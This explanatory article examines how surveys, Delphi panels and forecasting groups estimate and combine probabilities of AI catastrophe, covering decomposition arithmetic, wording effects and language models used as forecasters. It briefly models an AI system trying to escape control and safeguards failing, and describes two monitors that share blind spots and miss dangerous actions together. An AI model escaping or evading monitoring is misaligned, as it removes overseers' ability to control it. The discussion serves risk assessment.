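# How evaluators split and combine estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

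## What a catastrophe probability means and how its parts combine

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, from mass death or economic ruin to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. No catastrophe of the worst kind has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. Evaluators have to rely on judgment, models of how a disaster would unfold, or both. Some estimate the overall probability directly. Others use decomposition, which means answering separate questions about parts of the event and then combining the answers.

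The evaluators who do this work include survey teams, who question hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, and forecasting groups, who question experts and people with strong records of prediction. Risk modellers trace causal routes from a hazard to a harm and attach numbers to the steps. Safety teams at AI companies assess their own systems, and outside reviewers check the assessments. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one way to combine these roles, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance.

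Evaluators with the same beliefs can seem to disagree when a reader sees only their headline figures, because they may have answered different questions. Suppose three evaluators all put the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 at 10% from people using AI to make weapons, 5% from humans losing control of an AI system, and 2% from a failure of AI-run infrastructure, and treat the three risks as independent. The first two risks match the broad paths that experts generally worry about, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). One evaluator is asked for the overall chance and answers 16%. Another is asked for a separate figure for each risk, and the largest is 10%. The third is asked to assume that no government will act, and might answer 20% for loss of control alone.

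It is hard to say how much real disagreement comes from imprecise terms. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that they account for some of the disagreement in the field, and cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave AI-induced existential catastrophe a probability 250 times that given by a group of skeptics. Lohn uses a six-sided die with three sides showing, one with a star and two blank, to illustrate how different questions about rolling a star have different correct answers. If the question is how likely a star is, one in three is a fair answer, going by the visible sides. If it is how confident the evidence allows anyone to be in a star, the answer is one in six, because only one side is known to have one. If it is whether a star could come up, the answer is four in six, because the three hidden sides might also have stars.

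Experts' forecasts can also change greatly with the format of a question, even when its meaning barely changes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave random subgroups different wordings. The combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance on machines being able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The occupation group first worked through several particular jobs, and only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seventy years.

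### Fixing the top event

Engineers call the outcome whose probability they want to estimate the "top event", because nuclear risk analysts draw it at the top of their diagrams. An AI catastrophe has no definite probability until someone specifies how severe it must be, the date by which it must happen, what part AI must play in it, and what to assume about the rest of the world.

Severity makes the largest difference. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put several versions of the question to one panel of AI experts. The median answers ran from less than a tenth of a percent to well over half:

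| Event | Deadline | Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | none specified | 62% |
| AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | slow | 0.08% |
| Same | 2050 | slow | 1% |
| Same | 2030 | rapid | 1% |
| Same | 2050 | rapid | 5% |
| Same | 2100 | rapid | 10% |

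A threshold with an "or" in it needs particular care because different kinds of harm can meet it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in rounds that lets experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A financial loss of that size therefore counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, whereas the forecasting panel would put it in the same category as an accident with fifty deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have focused on one type of harm and neglected the others. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35%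 by 2030. Their own panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10% over about the same period.

The number of deaths alone cannot define the most severe outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real influence over civilization's long-term course. Someone who thinks AI will probably take control and probably leave humans alive will give a high probability for disempowerment and a low one for extinction.

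The probability of catastrophe depends on the deadline because risk accumulates over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, uses a hazard rate. This is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Over ten years, the same hazard gives about 70%. Two people who agree about the risk in every month could therefore report very different probabilities if they use different deadlines. Survey respondents may not reason this way. When Grace and colleagues added "within the next 100 years" to an extinction question that had no deadline, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without the deadline. Perhaps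 respondents expected nearly all of the risk to fall within this century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date.

AI's causal role in a catastrophe is harder to specify than a date. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Under rapid progress, the median expert estimated a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The gap between these figures depends on what counts as "AI-related".

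Naming a cause can even raise people's estimates of a catastrophe's probability. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked 661 others about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Any catastrophe that fits the second question also fits the first, so a consistent person could not give the second a higher probability. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

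An estimate also depends on the evaluator's other assumptions. A probability that rests on an assumption is a conditional probability, written P(B | A), which means the probability of B if A happens. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates under two assumptions. The average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% with business as usual and 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Turning these figures into an overall forecast requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. A single word can also introduce an assumption. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard that reused the broad extinction question from Grace and colleagues and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.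 How much of the gap is due to that word is unclear, because the audience had chosen to come, picked from ranges instead of writing in a number as the researchers did, and answered more than two years later.

### The arithmetic of OR and AND

The parts of a top event can combine in two basic ways. In an OR combination, the top event happens if any one part happens, while in an AND combination it happens only if all of them do. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an AI example of each: Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares models the risk as a set of conditions any of which is enough.

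Take the OR case first, with the weapons, loss-of-control and infrastructure catastrophes at 10%, 5% and 2%. The total cannot be below 10%, because whenever the weapons catastrophe happens, the top event happens. Nor can it be above 17%, the sum, because adding the three figures already counts every possible case, and counts some of them more than once if two catastrophes can occur together. The total is exactly 10% if the two smaller catastrophes only ever happen alongside the weapons one, and exactly 17% if no two can happen together. If the three are independent, meaning that one happening leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.838. That leaves 16.2% for the top event. In general:

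- largest p ≤ P(at least one part) ≤ sum of the p's, or 1 if the sum is greater
- under independence, P(at least one part) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These limits are tight for a short list of small probabilities but almost useless for a long list. Saeri and colleagues' experts put 18 risks at 10% or more. If those risks were independent, the chance of some catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but the limits alone allow anything from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the risks as independent because they did not assess the joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

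An AND combination calls for multiplication, and each factor has to be conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Say there is a 50% chance that a company builds an AI system able to escape its control, a 20% chance that such a system tries, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail against a capable system that is trying. Multiplying these gives the pathway a probability of 3%. The steps don't have to be independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them. But each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. An analyst who instead used the safeguards' failure rate in ordinary operation, say 5%, would multiply correctly and still report 0.5%, one sixth of the correct figure.

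Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give an answer that is far off. Suppose three steps must all occur, and their unconditional probabilities are 10%, 5% and 2%. If the steps are independent, the combined probability is 0.01%. If they may be dependent, it could be anywhere from zero to 2%, which is two hundred times the independent figure. In an OR combination, where any one of the three is enough, the same numbers give a probability between 10% and 17%, a range of less than a factor of two. Wrongly assuming independence therefore causes little error in a short list of alternatives but can cause a large one in a chain of required steps.

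Actual disasters mix the two forms, so a catastrophe might happen if A and B both hold, or if C does. With a 3% chance of the escape pathway and a 10% chance of the weapons catastrophe, the chance of at least one is between 10% and 13%, or 12.7% if they are independent.

### Overlap, omission and dependence

Sound arithmetic still gives a wrong total when the parts are badly drawn or badly understood, and this happens in three ways.

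Two categories overlap when the same disaster fits under both. In an example Saeri and colleagues give from their own list, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Adding the two figures counts that disaster twice. To avoid this, evaluators can subtract the shared portion, using P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), or redraw the categories so that each disaster fits only one. If 3 of the 5 percentage points for loss of control come from scenarios involving weapons that the weapons category already covers, the two categories total 12%, not 15%. The three endpoints in Sienicki and Sienicki also overlap, so adding their probabilities does not give the probability of existential catastrophe.

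Omitting a failure category makes an OR total too low, while omitting a necessary step makes a pathway look more likely than it is. Even a well-estimated pathway leaves out every other route to the same outcome. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) says that the product of the report's premise probabilities is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, since one could occur without all of the premises being true.

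Evaluators can also easily leave out the chance that their own reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculated probability is conditional on the calculation being sound. For example, an expert might calculate a risk of one in a million, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a fatal flaw and a risk of one in a hundred if it does. The possible flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. This matters most for tiny probabilities, such as the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider that Ord and colleagues used as their test case. It matters less for an estimate of 10%, but a good deal for a developer's claim that some pathway is extremely unlikely.

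Separate events are dependent when their chances rise and fall together. Suppose a company runs two monitors over an AI system, and each misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both monitors fail together 1% of the time. If both monitors are built on the same underlying model and share its blind spots, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time. Dependence has the opposite effect on the chance that at least one of several failures occurs. For two categories of failure at 10% each, that chance is 19% if they are independent and only 10% if they always occur together. Ignoring a shared cause therefore understates the risk that a chain of safeguards fails and overstates the total risk from a list of dangers. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between event probabilities. One reason to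 expect such dependencies, given by Sienicki and Sienicki, is that essential institutions may come to rely on the same models and infrastructure.

### Splitting an event and merging people

Decomposition is easy to confuse with pooling, which merges several people's probabilities for the same event into one. Both turn a set of numbers into a single figure, but they use different arithmetic. If 10%, 5% and 2% are one person's probabilities for three kinds of catastrophe, the probability of at least one is between 10% and 17%. If they are three people's probabilities for the same catastrophe, adding them would be wrong, and the sensible summary is some kind of average, such as the plain mean of 5.7%.

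Many studies combine both the parts of an estimate and the answers of different people, and the order matters. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk before taking the median, so every ratio reflects one person's beliefs. Saeri and colleagues averaged within each category, and their experts rated only the risks they had expertise in. Because different people rated different categories, a total across all 24 might not match any one expert's beliefs.

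Medians can make this worse. If three experts each give 10% to a different kind of catastrophe and zero to the other two, each expert puts the overall chance at 10%. But the median for each kind is zero, so the medians sum to zero.

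## Asking for one overall figure

A holistic estimate is a probability for the top event that someone gives directly, without estimating any parts first. Evaluators describe the event and set a deadline, ask each person for a number, and usually report the median. Because there are no partial estimates to combine, overlapping categories and missed dependencies can't cause arithmetic errors. But nobody can see how a person reached the number. An expert who answers 5% may have thought mostly about engineered viruses, mostly about AI systems escaping control, or about neither in any detail. Some surveys also ask for written reasons, which helps, but people rarely explain how much weight they gave each one.

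### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. The ninth wave of questions, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, also went to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-range prediction. The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave one probability for a catastrophe from any source and another for one that AI directly causes.

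The institute also asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares the median expert's answers with forecasts the institute collected from language models in September 2026.

| Who forecast, and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
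|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says the risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the figure for 2030 is more than twelve times as high.

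A forecast that doesn't assume a scenario should be an average of the forecasts under each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The 2030 figures imply about 24%, and the 2100 figures 37.5%. One person with consistent beliefs would give rapid progress the same weight for every catastrophe deadline, because both scenarios always describe progress up to 2030. Medians from a whole panel don't have to be consistent in this way, and progress could also fall between the two scenarios. The mismatch is small, since a 25% weight would make the 2100 forecast 4% instead of 5%.

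An earlier LEAP result is a forecast of the panel's own answers, so it isn't a direct check on that weight. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute's report first presented the 23% as a probability, and the institute changed the text after critics objected. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability, because someone who feels sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

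The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next from military systems. The experts' 62% is 31 times their figure for a catastrophe by the same date, partly because a disaster can kill 50 people without killing hundreds of millions. Some forecasters also argued that smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protections before anything reached the larger threshold. On that view, a smaller disaster could make a catastrophe less likely, so a high estimate for smaller disasters is no reason to raise the estimate for a catastrophe.

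### Language models as forecasters

The language models' figures come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with only one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model forecasts the probability of a global catastrophe with AI as the "proximate cause", and AIRO reports the median.

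The models' estimate was close to the experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050 (6% against 2%). The 6% is even higher than the 5% that experts gave on the assumption of rapid progress. The models may have assigned rapid progress a very high probability, or they may have rated AI as more dangerous at any given level of ability. A single overall figure can't separate these explanations. AI also makes up a larger share of the models' total catastrophe risk by 2050. Dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes gives about 70% for the models (6% / 8.5%) and a little under half for the experts (2% / 4.2%).

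AIRO does collect one relevant conditional forecast. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again assuming faster progress than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. This change is much smaller than the experts' twelvefold change, but the assumption is also much milder.

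The four forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6% and ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, neither middle forecast can have been much below 4.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore fairly similar, and Opus 5's was a third or less of each of the others.

The institute argues that the models should be taken seriously because one of them matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. That result is good evidence of skill on questions that have already resolved, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting 2050, because nobody can score those forecasts until the outcomes are known.

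Agreement between models is not strong evidence either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models Grace and colleagues' broad question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to be making independent judgments, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasts or experts. The models may be repeating an average of what people have written, which would hide how much those people disagree.

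The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate but raised the top of its plausible range. A model's answer could also change from run to run. Only about half of the variation between single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, so Kauk averaged five runs.

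Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 are close, but they are probabilities of different events. A takeover that left everyone alive would count only toward Kauk's figure, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to recover would count only toward AIRO's.

### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of format comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast global risks and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI, and few people changed their minds despite payments for persuading others. In a later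 check, the groups' short-range forecasts were about equally accurate.

Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks. That could be reasonable, for instance if they expected AI to make the other dangers worse. But a holistic estimate may also partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster. Recruitment may have affected the estimates too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes a strong interest in extinction risks.

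The institute separately asked members of the public about human extinction. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds of the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. One explanation is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 5% feels like "very unlikely". They see odds used for lotteries and lightning, where "very unlikely" means one in a million.

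One commenter on the announcement suggested, though, that the drop might have come more from the many examples of very unlikely events shown to respondents than from the use of odds. To separate the two effects, the commenter proposed having one group answer in percentages after seeing tiny probabilities, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another answer in odds after seeing familiar ones, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin.

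This test was on the public, not on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect and guessed that it would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the effect on the public was six orders of magnitude. A hundredfold effect, for example, would reduce a researcher's estimate from 5% to 1 in 2,000.

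Some indirect evidence supports the employee. Participants in the tournament gave their forecasts for extinction from AI as percentages, and these ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The median expert answer to one LEAP question was 0.08%. So people in these groups will write very small percentages when they mean them. It is still unknown whether they would write even smaller numbers as odds. Members of the public probably didn't have either 5% or 1 in 15 million in mind before the survey.

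### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Respondents to the big researcher surveys probably have more practice with probabilities than the public but less than the forecasters. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four of these surveys, including the one by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in both 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It also mentions another survey that got 2% with a similar question.

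In 2023 every respondent received that question and one of three more direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10% for the question that named human inability to control AI and 5% for the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to the wording. That is fair, but stronger claims depend on which question was asked. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across them. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to say that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, or that most do not.

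Some critics object to the questions as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One worry is that people who dislike this framing drop out and leave a more worried sample. AI Impacts answers this well. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Another worry is that the questions themselves make extinction seem a serious possibility. The median from respondents who had thought little about the subject doesn't address this, since they are probably the easiest for a question to influence.

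AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People like round numbers, so many answers are likely to be exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift between the two can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to make the median 10%.

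The gap between the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation also remains, though it has shrunk from 69 years to 56. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098.

The wording can also change when people repeat a survey's result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if building continues. But the survey question also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Portfolio warns its readers about this confusion. Even an accurate quotation can mislead. Inside AI companies, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, but most people would take it as they would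 a 10% chance of a plane crash.

AI researchers may rarely mention catastrophe unless they are asked for its probability. Portfolio reports that when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more, day to day, about disinformation.

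### Boxes, sliders and words

The way people enter an answer on a form can affect the estimate they give. AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to roughly 570 people and had them answer with a text box, a slider or buttons. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, the method significantly affected both their first estimates and how much they changed them after reading an argument. When shown without counterarguments, the arguments raised the estimates by an average of only 1.3%.

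Asking respondents to choose a range also loses detail. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median member of the Harvard audience picked 40–60%. The reported median of 50% is the midpoint of that range, and the true median could be anywhere in it.

Answers given in words are even vaguer than figures. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and asked how plausible it was that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the researchers, 30.4% answered "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible", according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* opens by saying that nearly two thirds of the researchers find a major risk within five years plausible, and mentions the self-improving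 AI only later. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported what seems to be the same survey in English in November.

Cybernews also asked for a number, and more than four in ten researchers put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. The verbal answers could not have shown this, because one researcher might use "somewhat plausible" for a 2% risk and another for a 40% risk.

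## Asking for a figure for each kind of failure

Evaluators can also ask for a separate probability for each failure category, meaning each type of route to the top event. The answers show where people think the danger lies, which a holistic estimate can't. Combining them into an overall probability is much harder, as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows.

The study's 24 categories come from a catalog that Slattery and colleagues built by sorting 1,725 published descriptions of AI risks. The categories range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Because experts rated only the categories they knew about, the number of ratings varied from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

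For each category, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by September 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from a research group behind the study, gives the example of 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would put it at 20%. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November.

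The study's figure for each category is the mean number of points that experts put on "catastrophic". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, describes it as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic", but experts did not choose a single level. A figure of 20% could mean that every expert gave "catastrophic" 20 points, or that one in five gave it all 100 and the rest gave it none.

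### The figures with and without mitigation

The table shows seven of the categories under both of the study's assumptions, business as usual and pragmatic mitigation. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigation figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), a trade news report on the study.

| Category | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation |
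|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | not given | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | not given | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the mean changed. The intervals show how much the figures depend on which experts took part. They don't show how far individual experts disagreed, or how far the whole group might be from the truth. Even so, they are wide enough to make the order of the top few categories uncertain. The interval for false information also reaches below 10%, so the count of 18 categories at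 10% or more could easily have been slightly different.

With mitigation, the four categories in the table stay above 10%, as does inequality and unemployment, at 11%. All 24 categories stay above 5%. The largest falls in percentage points are mostly in the categories that started highest, though Saeri and colleagues note that these may simply have had further to fall. Proportional changes are more informative. The figure for competitive dynamics, which covers companies and states racing to deploy unsafe AI, drops by more than half, while the figure for environmental harm drops by less than a third. Experts seem to think modest policies would do more about racing than about energy use, although each expert had to imagine what those policies would be.

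These percentages are a better guide to catastrophic risk than the study's severity ranking, which uses a weighted average of the five levels, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A category certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of negligible harm scores only 2. False information therefore ranked among the five most severe risks, while environmental harm did not, despite its higher chance of catastrophe.

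### Can the categories be added?

Within one category, the five levels of harm can't overlap and their shares must add up to 100%. No such rule links the categories, so an expert can give 30% to each of ten categories without having to consider what that implies about the total.

According to a supplement to the study, the 24 categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. According to a more accurate footnote in the main text, Slattery and colleagues filed each published risk under the most relevant category, without treating the categories as exclusive. That works for sorting documents, but a real disaster can belong in several categories. For example, a pandemic would count in four if a company racing its rivals (competitive dynamics) released a poorly regulated model (governance failure) that could design pathogens (dangerous capabilities), and a terrorist used it to make the pathogen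 responsible (weapons and cyberattacks).

The experts' comments suggest that they handled this overlap in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure, arguing that it does little harm in itself since its effects belong under other headings. Two people with the same view of the future could therefore fill in the survey quite differently. Experts also cited losses from scams as evidence of catastrophic harm under both false information and fraud, so some of those losses are probably counted twice.

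The 18 categories at 10% or more allow a total anywhere from 21.5% to certainty. That range is too wide to be much use, but the sum of the figures contains some more information. With the highest category at 21.5% and the other 17 at their minimum of 10%, the sum is 191.5%. Whatever the dependence between categories, the sum equals the average number of categories that turn catastrophic, which here is about 1.9. It follows that:

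- P(at least one catastrophe) = sum of the p's ÷ average number of categories that turn catastrophic, when any do

The total could be as low as 21.5% only if futures with a catastrophe had catastrophes in about nine of the 18 categories on average (1.915 ÷ 0.215). That is hard to believe, even with heavy overlap. If the pandemic example were typical and four categories usually turned catastrophic together, the total would be about 48%. With three it would be 64%, and with two 96%. Someone who takes the category figures at face value should therefore probably put the total well above 21.5%. How far above depends on how many categories usually turn catastrophic together, which nobody asked the experts to estimate.

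Mitigation changes the lower limit much more than it changes the total for independent categories. If each of the six remaining categories has at least a 5% chance under business as usual, that total is at least 90% for all 24. With mitigation, the figures above still imply a total of at least 80%, but the lower limit falls from 21.5% to 12%. The total stays high because even fairly small probabilities combine to near certainty across so many independent categories.

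Even the 21.5% limit may not hold for the whole panel, because only 120 of the 272 experts rated dangerous capabilities and the rest might have given lower figures. Each expert's overall probability must be at least as high as the highest figure that expert gave to any category. The study's data are public, and if they link each expert's answers across categories, anyone could average those highest figures to get a lower limit for the whole panel.

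Saeri and colleagues put their warning about the joint probability in a footnote. The study's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the 18 categories and omits the warning.

### Why the figures dwarf overall forecasts

The median LEAP expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 72 times as high. One kind of catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe of any kind, so the overall probabilities must differ by a factor of at least 72. The factor would be 333 if the Delphi experts thought some catastrophe was certain.

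The definition of catastrophe probably explains most of this. LEAP defined it as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. The Delphi study set the threshold at a million deaths or the top level of any of nine other kinds of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale, experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. Each category is therefore an OR combination of ten harms. If each harm had an independent 2% chance of reaching the top level, the probability for the category would be 18%.

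Some of those top levels are also much easier to reach than others. A power failure across several countries counts as catastrophic, and so does a global authoritarian lock-in, which Saeri and colleagues admit may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion. One expert asked where a loss between the two should go, and anyone who counted such a loss as catastrophic would have raised the catastrophe figure.

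The financial threshold may matter most. In several comments, experts treat it as a total over five years, or $20 billion a year, and say that cyberattacks or scams have already passed it. On this reading, their claim is plausible. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progress is slow. Five years of such losses would exceed $100 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of them. Another Delphi expert calculated that a million software engineers losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also count as a catastrophe, even in a future that was going well for most people. These experts could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while thinking mass death very unlikely.

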